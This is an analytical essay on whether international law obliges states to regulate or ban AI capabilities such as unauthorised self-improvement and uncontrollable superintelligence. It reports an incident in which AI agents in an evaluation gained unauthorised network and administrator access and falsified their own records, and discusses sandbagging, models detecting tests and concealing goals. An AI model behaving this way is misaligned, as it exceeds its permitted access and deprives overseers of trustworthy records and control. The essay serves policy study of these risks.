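Anthropic tests whether its models could substitute for its research staff by giving them real engineering problems that its staff have solved. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, and the company thinks a model able to substitute for those staff would score about 85%. It also says it has not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. It reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. Anthropic chose both the test and the pass mark, and it has an interest in the result, but it reports that METR's outside testing was consistent with its assessment.

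Cunningham, an economist at METR, worked with Althoff and other academic economists on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which examines when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or more computing power. In the paper's basic model, better algorithms affect the discovery of further improvements in two ways. The direct effect is often weak because the easier ideas are found first. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI models, which then help to find new algorithms.

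They measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows a 1% change in another. The condition for acceleration that sustains itself is:

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.3 and a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5%. If a 1% rise in capability increases the rate of discovery by 1%, the total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.8, and growth gradually slows. If it increases the rate by 1.6%, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. These numbers are invented, but they show why AI can contribute a great deal to its own improvement without causing runaway progress.

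Cunningham and colleagues estimate from data that for AI progress to accelerate self-sustainingly, a one-point rise on a combined index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been around 9%. It seems to be increasing, so they do not rule out such acceleration in the near future, but they stress that the data and the model are very uncertain. A shortage of computing power, data or human judgment could weaken AI's effect on its own progress, and full automation of research would not guarantee an explosion in capability.

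Both sources find that the feared capability has not yet appeared. As with replication, models can do parts of the work, but for self-improvement there are estimates of the whole process, and they fall below the relevant thresholds. These estimates mostly concern speed and do not show whether a model would try to improve itself without permission, which the proposed red lines would forbid.

There is still a plausible indication of risk. The mechanism is clear, people already use AI for part of the work, and the best available estimate of the gain is more than half what the model requires. A government could reasonably doubt that the remaining gap will close, but it would find it hard to justify ignoring the risk.

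### Superintelligence beyond human control

The evidence about superintelligence is all indirect. AISI describes humanity losing control of very powerful AI as a "hypothetical but potentially catastrophic scenario" that many experts take seriously. AISI uses "hypothetical" to mean that this has not happened. EU judges use the word more narrowly, for a risk with no scientific support, so AISI's description does not settle whether the danger passes their test.

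The fear is that someone will be able to build superintelligence and that people will be unable to control it. The evidence for the first claim is mainly that AI abilities have been growing quickly. AISI considers it plausible that this growth will lead in the coming years to systems widely accepted as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. But it warns readers not to treat its report as a forecast, and superintelligence would be a step beyond artificial general intelligence.

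Weaker systems provide some evidence for the second claim. During the Hugging Face incident, agents looked for ways to alter their own records. METR found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it on a small scale. This matters because people can supervise a system only if they know what it has done. However, activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended, and nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents could have prevented OpenAI from shutting them down.

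AISI has also studied whether models deliberately perform badly in tests, which could hide a dangerous ability. Models can do this when told to. The institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs of models doing it unprompted and found none, but it acknowledges that its methods might miss them.

Neither the harm nor the capability has been shown, and it is uncertain how far behaviour in today's models can tell us about a much more intelligent one. The five capabilities therefore sort as follows:

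| Capability | Has the harm occurred? | Has a system shown the capability? | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised cyber intrusion | Yes | Yes | Performance against well-defended systems |
| Self-replication | No | In part, in controlled tests | Completing every step in real conditions |
| Help with known biological weapons | No | In part, mostly on computers | Effect of newer models on laboratory work |
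| Self-sustaining improvement | No | No | Whether the feedback will become strong enough |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | No | No | Whether anyone can build it, and whether people could control it |

### Do expert opinions and trend lines count?

The argument for banning superintelligence depends heavily on expert judgment and extrapolation, and so does part of the argument about self-improvement. If neither expert judgment nor extrapolation counts as an indication of risk, a government could wait until someone had built the dangerous system.

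The case for counting expert opinion is that someone has to judge which risks are plausible, and specialists usually know more about them than ministers do. An AI researcher who explains how a system might escape control is reasoning much as the judges of the Seabed Disputes Chamber did about commercial mining. If states required a demonstration before acting, the test would be useless against a disaster that could happen only once.

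The main objection is that surveys report beliefs without the evidence behind them, and experts can be badly wrong. Before the biology results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, and 12% without it. Hong and colleagues found that far fewer succeeded in either group, and that those with AI did no better. A government relying on the forecast would have believed AI more than doubled a novice's chance of success.

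Some predictions have also underestimated AI progress. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Experts' mistakes therefore do not justify assuming that the danger is always smaller than they say.

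One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. This opinion is more useful because readers can compare it with METR's findings. The findings cannot confirm the prediction in the essay's subtitle that the attack might be the last warning we get.

Trend lines are based on measurements, which makes them good evidence when the feared ability extends one that researchers already measure. If models complete longer cyberattacks every few months, it is reasonable to expect still longer ones, even though nobody has seen them yet.

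Trends in AI capabilities are much less reliable for predicting dates than for predicting direction. Suppose a model can complete a task that takes a person one hour. After two years, models would be able to complete eight-hour tasks if the task length doubled every eight months, and tasks of about 34 hours if it doubled every 4.7 months. Both trends point to greater danger, but a government deciding whether it has time to wait would draw different conclusions from them. A trend may also stop, for example because developers run short of computing power.

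Another difficulty with superintelligence is that researchers can measure how long a task a model can complete, but they don't know of any task length at which people would lose control of it. A model could complete month-long tasks and remain under human control, or escape supervision while still being worse than people at many things. Extrapolating the trend in task length therefore supports the claim that AI will become more capable much better than it supports the claim that people will lose control of it.

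Surveys alone would be a weak basis for finding plausible indications of that danger. Together with the trend, an explained mechanism and the misconduct already seen in weaker agents, they make the danger more than conjecture. But this judgment applies a low threshold. The evidence does not establish a reliable probability of disaster, and a government could accept that there are plausible indications while still thinking the danger unlikely.

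## The argument that states already have a duty to regulate AI

A government that finds the evidence plausible but thinks disaster unlikely may still want to know whether international law requires it to act. Druzin and colleagues argue that it does, even without a new treaty on AI. They are concerned with human extinction, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so it binds states that never signed a precautionary treaty.
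2. The principle covers threats that technology poses to human life, as well as damage to the environment.
3. Alarm among AI experts is great enough to meet the threshold of a threat of serious or irreversible damage.
4. Once that threshold is met, states have to act. The principle does not merely allow them to.
5. The right to life also requires states to protect people against foreseeable threats, including uncertain ones.
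6. States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

The authors use the right to life to give effect to precaution, but that right could also support a duty to regulate AI by itself. If human rights law already requires states to protect people against this kind of danger, they have that duty even if precaution applies only to the environment or is not a general principle of law.

### From precaution to a duty

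Most of the authority for the first two premises concerns custom or environmental law. Druzin and colleagues cite the WTO panel's doubts in *EC Biotech* in a footnote but do not answer them. They do answer Trouwborst's view that precaution applies only to the environment, but their examples support extending precaution to particular areas better than they support a general rule about technology.

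To show that AI meets the threshold, they rely on how many leading experts are worried. But Principle 15 refers to threats and damage, not to the number of people alarmed. They concede that a self-improving system might run into diminishing returns and stop, but answer that nobody can prudently rule out the danger and that proof may come too late. They compare AI with climate change in 1991, when Vanuatu's UN ambassador, Robert van Lierop, told negotiators that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

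This is a good answer to someone who demands proof, but it does not show which alarms a government has to take seriously. Van Lierop was talking about a warming effect that physicists had understood for decades. Very little can be ruled out completely, so the test has to be stricter than whether a harm can be ruled out, and the seabed judges' test of plausible indications meets that requirement. The misconduct and growing abilities that researchers have since observed in AI agents support this premise better than expert alarm does.

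The argument that precaution obliges states to act draws on the word "shall" in Principle 15, the 2011 seabed opinion, and *Pillbox 38* (2016), in which the EU's highest court said that the authorities had to act once they knew of "serious scientific information" about possible health risks from a relatively new product. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, wrote more cautiously that precaution is "potentially" an obligation to act.

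Druzin and colleagues also describe a weaker reading, on which precaution justifies regulation but does not require it. They quote a leading textbook that supports this reading and do not explain why it is wrong. The court's 2025 climate opinion is better support for their argument, because it treats disregarding plausible indications of risk as a failure of due diligence, but it concerns environmental harm.

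### What the right to life requires

The human rights argument avoids part of this difficulty because it concerns dangers to life from any source. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, requires the law to protect every human being's right to life and forbids arbitrary killing. A committee of independent experts monitors the covenant and publishes general comments explaining what it requires. These comments do not bind states as a judgment would, but courts often give them weight.

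The most relevant document is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019), which divides a state's obligations into a duty not to kill people arbitrarily and a duty to protect them from others. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, and human rights law does not bind companies directly. Companies should respect human rights under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, but these principles are not legally binding. The argument for regulating AI therefore depends mainly on the state's duty to protect.

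Paragraph 18 requires states to adopt "any appropriate laws or other measures" to protect life from all reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private entities. Paragraph 21 describes this as due diligence, so the measures must be reasonable and must not impose disproportionate burdens on the state. They may include continuous supervision of private businesses, such as hospitals and transport companies. A state can violate article 6 even if nobody dies.

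The duty can apply to dangers that do not come from a person. Paragraph 26 lists disease, industrial accidents and environmental damage among the conditions that states should address, and Druzin and colleagues cite a European judgment that applied the duty to a natural disaster. A government therefore could not escape the duty by arguing that an AI system had acted on its own after its developers lost control.

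### How foreseeable the threat must be

The European Court of Human Rights adopted a demanding standard in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned police protection for people under threat. According to Druzin and colleagues, a complainant had to show that the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a "real and immediate risk" to life. A complaint about a superintelligence that nobody has built would almost certainly fail that test, because the complainant could not show that the risk is immediate.

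The authors reply that *Osman* is about threats to particular individuals, and that the court has applied a less strict test to dangerous activities. They cite cases about a waste-collection site and a reservoir close to people's homes, in which the duty applied before the danger materialised. However, everyone knows that reservoirs can flood and waste can catch fire. Those dangers were potential only because the accident had not yet happened, whereas experts disagree about whether an uncontrollable AI system is possible at all.

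The UN committee's standard of "reasonably foreseeable" threats is easier to meet because it does not require the danger to be immediate. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders, the committee considered threats to life from sea level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. It found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could use the same reasoning to defend delaying AI regulation. Its critics would then have to show that the delay might leave too little time for effective action.

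The committee has not explained what "reasonably foreseeable" means when experts disagree about whether a danger exists. A government may know that people fear a disaster without having good reason to expect one. For example, a 2023 update of the US national plan for AI research listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence among the long-term risks, so the United States would find it hard to claim that it had never heard of the danger. But the plan did not describe the risk as likely, and a warning in a planning document is weak evidence that the threat is foreseeable in the legal sense.

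Precaution could fill this gap because it deals with disputed dangers. Druzin and colleagues point out that General Comment 36 explicitly endorses it, at least for environmental threats. But the endorsement is weaker than it looks. Under paragraph 62, states should "pay due regard to the precautionary approach".

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018) shows how its members chose those words. An earlier draft had asked states only to "take due note of" the approach. After members agreed on "due regard", Olivier de Frouville still found the wording too weak and proposed "implement" or "comply with". Yuval Shany, who was responsible for the draft, replied that precaution was "a controversial concept in international law" and that some states had objected to including it. De Frouville said he had seen no strong objections and called the approach a cornerstone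 of international law, but the committee kept "due regard".

Druzin and colleagues rely on Shany for their broader claim. He said at a meeting in 2016 that states need to deal with the causes of a violation, because intervening at the last minute would be like shutting the stable door after the horse had bolted. They combine this with the principle that human rights protections must work in practice, and conclude that precaution is a necessary part of the duty to protect life from any grave, large-scale threat. Their argument is reasonable as a view of how the committee should interpret article 6, but two years after that meeting the committee was unwilling to tell states to comply with precaution even in environmental matters.

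The right to life is a stronger basis for regulating dangers that do not depend on superintelligence. Paragraph 21 already requires states to take adequate measures against foreseeable killings by criminals and terrorist groups, and paragraph 66 requires them to stop people outside government from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. If AI models can help novices make known biological weapons, a government that ignored the problem would be in a weak legal position even if no one invoked precaution. The same applies to AI agents that could break into hospital systems. In these cases the type of harm is familiar, even if it is uncertain how much AI would add to it.

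### Duties to people in other countries

A few countries host most of the leading AI developers, so most of the people AI could endanger live elsewhere. Paragraph 22 of the general comment requires states to regulate activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people abroad. Under paragraph 63, a state owes duties to everyone whose *enjoyment* of the right to life is under its power or effective control. The usual test is whether the state controls the person, so this wording arguably extends the state's obligations (Northeastern University School of Law, *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life*, 2018).

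The committee chose this wording deliberately. Shany had proposed going back to a test of control over persons, but Andreas Zimmermann and Christof Heyns objected that this would narrow the rule. The committee also dropped a requirement that the effect on people abroad be "significant". Several governments disagreed with its approach. France and Norway thought it went further than the European Court of Human Rights. The United States denied that the covenant applies abroad, arguing that it protects only people who are both within a state's territory and under its jurisdiction.

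Even if the committee is right, it is not clear which effects are "direct". Suppose a company in one country releases a model, a criminal in a second country uses it to make a pathogen, and the pathogen kills people in a third. The company's home state could argue that the criminal's decision made the deaths an indirect effect. That argument would be weaker if the company's own system had attacked a foreign hospital during testing.

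This dispute matters less when the risk is human extinction, because everyone in the home state would die too, and the state undoubtedly owes them protection. The American objection would therefore not remove the duty, although it would prevent people abroad from claiming that the United States owed it to them.

Druzin and colleagues see an advantage in human rights law because its courts and committees can hear complaints, and they expect campaigners to bring cases like those over climate change. The prospects of such cases depend on the country. Individuals cannot complain to the UN Human Rights Committee about the United States, because it has not accepted that procedure. Another state could complain, but the committee could only make recommendations. China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but has not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues respond that the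 right to life is also customary law and so binds every state. The ban on arbitrary killing is widely accepted as custom, but it does not follow that custom also requires states to take precautions against a disputed technological danger. The prospects are better in Europe, because judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind the states concerned.

### From a duty to regulate to a duty to ban

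If the argument succeeds, a state must keep assessing the risks of AI and adopt laws that effectively deter threats to life. Druzin and colleagues take the details from European judgments on dangerous activities, which require rules on "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision". States must also investigate deaths and hold those responsible to account. Druzin and colleagues think that developers should bear more responsibility when they go ahead despite a grave risk they cannot predict.

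None of this amounts to a ban, since a state that licenses an activity expects to permit some of it. The authors acknowledge that states have a margin of discretion in choosing their means, and leave the form of regulation for others to examine.

They come closer to a ban in two places. First, they argue that no legitimate aim could justify losing control of AI and causing human extinction. They add that if nobody can design systems that respect the right to life, states must consider whether their AI programmes are compatible with that right at all. Second, they say no AI product should reach the market until its possible adverse effects are fully understood. But the first argument is based on the duty not to kill, which binds only the state and its agents. The second would shift the burden of proof to developers, and the authors admit that this shift does not yet have enough international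 support.

Discretion over means still has limits, because the measures have to be adequate. An employer who must keep workers safe can normally choose between fitting a guard to a machine, training the staff and switching the machine off. If no guard or training would prevent deaths, the employer has to switch it off. The argument for a ban needs a similar step:

1. A state must take adequate measures against a foreseeable threat to life.
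2. No measure short of banning a particular AI capability would be adequate.
3. The state must therefore ban that capability.

Supporters of red lines might defend step 2 by arguing that the harm could not be undone once the capability existed. This rules out measures that take effect only afterwards, such as compensation or an order to withdraw the system, but not a licensing authority that stops training when tests show warning signs. Supporters would also have to show that such an authority would miss the signs or act too late.

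Irreversibility means that any measure has to be extremely reliable, but a ban is not automatically the most reliable one. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten projects would each produce an uncontrollable system unless somebody stopped them, and that a licensing authority has an independent 90% chance of stopping each one. At least one project would then get through about 65% of the time, which is far too often if a single failure is fatal. A ban with a 95% chance of stopping each project would still fail about 40% of the time, while a licensing system with a 99% chance would fail only about 10% of the time.

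A ban may have advantages over licensing. Under a ban on very large training runs, inspectors who found one would know that it was illegal, whereas a licensing authority would have to judge whether each permitted run was safe. Companies would also press the authority to approve projects in which they had already invested. But a ban could drive work into secret laboratories that share nothing with safety researchers. Druzin and colleagues' own warning that AI will be hard to contain also weakens the case for a ban, as well as the case for licensing.

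Evidence that dangerous systems give no usable warning would best support step 2. The paper describes two ways this could happen. In a "fast takeoff", a system goes from below human intelligence to far above it in months or even minutes. Alternatively, a superintelligence hides its abilities to avoid being switched off. If either scenario is realistic, testing during development may not help. Both are still mostly theoretical, and AISI has seen models hide abilities in tests only when told to. Step 2 would look weaker if tests on smaller models repeatedly predicted the dangerous abilities of larger ones, and developers stopped in time.

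Concerns about containment also support the argument that states have a duty to regulate AI. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) argues that states should manage most risks from AI but prohibit some activities, and names weaponised and uncontainable AI as the most obvious candidates. He cites the precedent of Asilomar, California, where biologists met in 1975 to agree on guidelines for gene-splicing. They matched the required containment to the estimated risk and "deferred" certain high-risk experiments for which nobody could guarantee containment. Many countries soon made the guidelines a legal or funding requirement.

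The biologists' reason for prohibiting those experiments also fits step 2. Containment was the less restrictive measure, and where it could not be guaranteed, the remaining option was not to do the work. Supporters of an AI ban could cite the attack on Hugging Face as a failure of containment. Opponents could answer that better isolation might have prevented it, so the incident does not show that containment is impossible. Chesterman also notes that, unlike AI companies, the biologists mostly worked at public institutions and trusted one another to respect a pause. He proposes prohibitions for states to adopt and an international agency to enforce them, but does not claim that the law already requires these prohibitions.

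General Comment 36 contains a more direct precedent, which Druzin and colleagues do not rely on. In paragraph 65, the UN committee says that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment "should not be developed and put into operation" unless it has been established that their use complies with article 6 and other international law. The committee thus based an advance restriction on a technology on the right to life, and put the burden of proof on those who want the technology.

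The paragraph has limits as a model for other AI systems. It uses "should" rather than "must", and the phrase "developed *and* put into operation" might allow a state to develop such a weapon without using it. Weapons are also built to kill, so their effect on the right to life is easier to foresee than that of a general-purpose model. The next paragraph says that states must refrain from developing weapons of mass destruction, but it adds "in accordance with their international obligations", which refers to other rules such as treaties on those weapons. No comparable treaty covers superintelligence.

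Even if step 2 is true of a worldwide ban, it may be false of a ban in one country. If rival developers abroad would build the same system a few months later, stopping the work at home might save nobody. A single state cannot impose a worldwide ban, so at most it has a duty to seek one. Druzin and colleagues derive a duty to cooperate from precaution, and a state that refused even to discuss the danger might violate that duty. But a government could fulfil it by negotiating in good faith, even if it rejected the proposed prohibition because it preferred licensing.

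## Where the environmental model does not fit AI

Governments negotiating over AI in good faith would probably start from texts they already know, such as the Antarctic mining ban and the rules on ocean fertilization. Those texts cover activities that happen in a particular place, do physical damage, and seemed to offer little profit when the texts were written. AI differs in each respect. Some of these differences weaken the case for copying the environmental rules, but others strengthen it or mainly affect how a ban should be drafted.

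### A new scientific panel

The judges in the climate cases could rely on the IPCC. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. According to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington, the panel has 40 members serving from February 2026 to February 2029 and will report every year.

In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may be too late to act by the time they have it. This is close to the reasoning behind Principle 15. The panel also found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It said it could not draw confident conclusions on several subjects, including how far AI raises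 the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed this with a brief on the Hugging Face attack, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

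A court would find it harder to rely on this panel than on the IPCC. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes the summaries hard for them to dispute later. The AI panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and none has to endorse every point. They have no mandate to cover military AI or prescribe policy. On the day they released the brief, several members criticised the apocalyptic language some people in the industry use about AI, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", on which experts still disagree.

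But the IPCC was also new when states adopted the climate convention in 1992. It had been founded in 1988 and had published its first assessment in 1990. The AI panel's caution may also make its findings more persuasive. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

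### Abilities are not tied to a place

The Antarctic mining ban applies to one continent and the fertilization rules apply to the sea, but a red line on an AI capability would apply wherever a system runs. Anyone who has a finished model can copy it to another country. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of a model after publishing its weights. A government can close a mine but can't recall a published model, which is a reason to act earlier on AI than on mining.

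A harder problem is that a model's abilities depend on its surroundings. The panel wants evaluators to assess the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, because testing the model alone is not enough. A model that cannot improve itself in a chat window might do so with a code editor, a large cluster of chips and a week to work. A developer could therefore cross a red line without training anything new.

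States could avoid some of this difficulty by regulating what people do, as the Cartagena Protocol does for modified organisms. An AI treaty could cover training above a certain scale and connecting a model to the computers that train its successors. Such rules would catch some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones, but companies would know whether the rules applied to them.

### Evidence from systems that may react to a test

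Biologists can count the animals on a patch of seabed before and after a mining trial, and they know how sediment kills those animals, but nobody can take a baseline measurement of an AI design that does not exist. Existing systems are also difficult to study because they may behave differently during a test. The UN panel reports that some models detect when they are being tested, and that researchers increasingly see models mislead people in practice.

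Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous models and gives no false alarms. A clean result then reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught detect that they are being tested and behave well, a clean result still reduces the chance, but only to about 6%.

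Better engineering may not help either. Ordinary faults usually become rarer as a system improves. But if a system is pursuing a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, improving its planning "can instead strengthen the unwanted behavior", according to the September brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A record of fewer mistakes is therefore weaker evidence of safety for AI than for mining equipment.

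The contrast with environmental science is easy to exaggerate, though. Scientists still do not know how far the effects of seabed mining would spread. Unlike oceanographers, AI researchers can run the same system thousands of times, changing one condition at a time, and can look inside it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest. Outside evaluators could use this method on private models only if companies gave them deeper access.

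Unreliable tests are a reason for caution, since a clean result proves less. But if supporters of a ban treat every bad result as evidence of danger and every good one as evidence of concealment, no result could count against the danger, and the rule in *Pfizer* against mere conjecture would exclude nothing. Supporters therefore need to specify in advance what evidence would reassure them.

### When the experiment is the hazard

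Scientists learned something about ocean fertilization by adding a few tonnes of iron to the sea, but building a self-improving AI system to find out whether it is dangerous may itself create the danger.

The Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the agents gained unauthorised internet and administrator access, and their activity also reached an OpenAI research cluster. The brief found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

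The panel's members draw two lessons from the attack. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. If that were the only problem, better containment would make a research exception workable. But they are more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. A more capable agent might then understand its safeguards and plan around them, so containment would become less reliable just as the research became more important.

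A research exception could allow for both possibilities by setting stricter conditions for more capable systems. Experiments on small models might only have to be recorded, while those on larger models would require isolated computers and outside monitors. But researchers understand how a model's size relates to its danger less well than they understand how iron affects plankton, so a limit on computing power would be a less precise safeguard.

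### What a ban would give up

Governments gave up very little when they banned Antarctic mining, since nobody had found a deposit worth exploiting. AI, by contrast, already has large benefits. The AI system AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use its predictions.

AI can also reduce other risks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after it began using advanced models, up from roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. An advanced model also found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. A ban that delayed better models might leave such flaws in place for attackers to exploit, although attackers can also use the models to find them.

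How many benefits would be lost to a ban depends on what it covers. The panel finds that AI built for particular tasks is producing measurable gains in science, health, education and agriculture, and that it is easier to govern in high-stakes fields than general-purpose AI. Doctors in India have used one such system to help screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. A ban on self-improving systems would not affect that work, but it might slow the search for software flaws, which relies on more general models.

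Economic forecasts differ too widely to settle how much the world would lose from a ban. The panel cites conservative estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and a full-automation scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The largest gains would come from systems that could replace people in most work, and these are close to the systems that supporters of a ban fear most. A government that expects little from AI would lose less from a ban, but it probably also has less reason to think one is needed.

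### Harder to see, but easier to locate

A seabed mine needs ships and machinery at sea, where others can see them. AI training takes place indoors, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its computers are doing. Even inspectors inside could have trouble working out what a system was able to do. According to the panel, checking whether AI systems function as intended is an open challenge.

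The equipment is much easier to trace. At several stages of the supply chain, a single company has at least 80% of the world market, including ASML, which makes machines for printing advanced chips, TSMC, which manufactures the chips, and NVIDIA, which designs them. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, so two governments could supervise about 90% of it. By contrast, anyone with a ship and enough iron can fertilize the ocean, and the public learned of the Haida Gwaii release about three months after it happened.

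This makes a limit on very large training runs easier to enforce than a limit on self-improvement. A company could let a system rewrite its own software on computers the company already owned, without ordering new chips. To detect that, inspectors would need records of what the system had done. The figures also cover only known clusters, and better methods may reduce the computing power a dangerous system needs.

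### Fear of a rival

Governments expect a military advantage from AI, which no country expected from mining Antarctica. If a state obeys an AI ban while its rival cheats, it might lose far more than the mineral income it would have lost in Antarctica. The UN panel cannot help much with this problem, because its mandate excludes military AI.

But the fear of a rival depends partly on how dangerous governments think the system is. Suppose a state gains 10 if only it has a powerful system and loses 10 if only its rival has one. If both have one, the advantages cancel out. Each system also has an independent chance of escaping control, in which case both states would lose 100.

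If that chance is 5%, a state gains 4.5 on average by building while its rival holds back. If the rival builds, the state loses 9.75 by building too and 14.5 by holding back. So each state does better by building, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built. If the chance is 20%, a state loses 12 on average by building alone. If the rival builds, the state loses 36 by building too and 28 by holding back, so each state does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

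With these invented figures, the incentives change when the chance is between about 9% and 10%. Below that range, a ban needs inspections and penalties to survive, while above it a well-informed government would hold back even without a treaty. Real governments may disagree about the danger, and one that thinks it can control the system will keep building. Shared evidence could therefore help justify a ban and make states more willing to obey it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thinks coordinated action on shared standards could help avoid a race to the bottom between companies and between countries.

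### Testing a ban on unauthorised self-improvement

The Global Call gives the example of a ban on systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Environmental law does not apply directly to such a ban, but states drafting a treaty might want it to meet the standards they accept elsewhere.

Drafters would first have to decide whether to ban AI's ability to improve AI without permission or the practice of letting it do so. A ban on the ability might cover existing products. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and an agent that can edit the code used to train its successor may already have some of this ability unless someone has blocked its access. A ban on the practice would forbid anyone to let a system change itself, or train a successor, without a person's approval. This would be easier to obey but would give less protection,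 because a system that has the ability might use it after a security failure.

The ban meets the precautionary approach's requirement of a threat, because supporters can describe how the harm would happen. A system would improve faster than people could check the changes, until they could no longer correct it.

The ban also meets the seriousness requirement if it covers only systems that could become hard to stop. A program that teaches itself to play better chess overnight does not threaten serious or irreversible damage, but the word "significantly" does not exclude it, since the improvement may be large. The drafters would need to limit the ban to general-purpose systems or those with access to important computer networks.

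The ban meets the low evidentiary threshold of plausible indications. The UN panel cites results in which AI agents did better than human researchers on research engineering tasks that took up to two hours, but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The panel treats these results as a minimum because models have improved since. However, it expects self-improving agents only in the long term, and estimates by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI's contribution to its own progress is still too small to sustain an acceleration. Given this evidence, a careful government must consider the danger, but experts could reasonably disagree about how urgent it is.

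Whether the ban is proportionate depends on what authorisation involves. If a responsible person can approve each significant change, the ban works like a permit system and its main effect is delay. For example, if a system needs one hour to improve itself and a reviewer needs 24 hours to check the result, each round takes 25 hours instead of one. That is a heavy burden on a company in a hurry, but the rule is meant to slow the process to a speed people can follow. This version of the ban is probably proportionate. A ban on the ability itself would be much more open to dispute, because it could stop useful coding tools that nobody had allowed to modify themselves.

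A permit system would also protect no one if reviewers approved changes they did not understand. The panel warns that adding a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve the outcome. The treaty would therefore have to specify what reviewers must check and give them enough time and the power to refuse.

A research exception is workable for small models but disputed for the most capable ones. One possible safeguard, taken from the fertilization rules, is to make researchers predict the effects of their experiment. An AI laboratory could similarly state how much it expects a system to improve in each round, and stop if the system improves more than predicted. This would work only if the measurements were reliable, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise when it is being tested.

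As worded, the Global Call's example fails the last test because it includes no condition for lifting the ban. This omission matters less than it would in an absolute ban, since people can authorise particular improvements. But the rule would restrain companies very little if they could authorise improvements to their own systems, and a regulator would need criteria for deciding which improvements to authorise.

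States could write such criteria. They might let a laboratory automate more of the approval process once its reviewers had shown they could find harmful changes that testers had secretly inserted. Finding 300 in a row would support the claim, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the reviewers miss fewer than one in a hundred changes of that kind. It would not show that they could find kinds of changes that no tester had thought of.

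### Where the answers change for superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence does as well on threat and seriousness but worse on most of the other tests:

| Test | Unauthorised self-improvement | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Passes | Passes |
| Seriousness | Passes if limited to systems that could become hard to stop | Passes |
| Evidence | Passes the low threshold | Passes narrowly, with more dispute |
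| Proportionality | Probably passes as a permit system | Disputed |
| Research exception | Disputed for the most capable models | Fails for superintelligence itself |
| Condition for lifting | Fails as worded, but drafters could add one | Disputed, because nobody has agreed how to measure it |

The evidence for banning superintelligence is weaker than the evidence for banning automated AI research. People already use AI for parts of AI research, but any argument about superintelligence has to extrapolate from much weaker systems.

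The ban on superintelligence is harder to justify as proportionate because no one could authorise an exception, so it would also give up any benefits of a safe superintelligence. A court would ask whether a milder measure would be enough, such as the ban on unauthorised self-improvement. Supporters of the wider ban would have to explain why it would not. They could argue that a company might build superintelligence deliberately, with a person approving every step, and lose control only at the end. This argument holds only if a licensing authority would be unlikely to stop such a project earlier.

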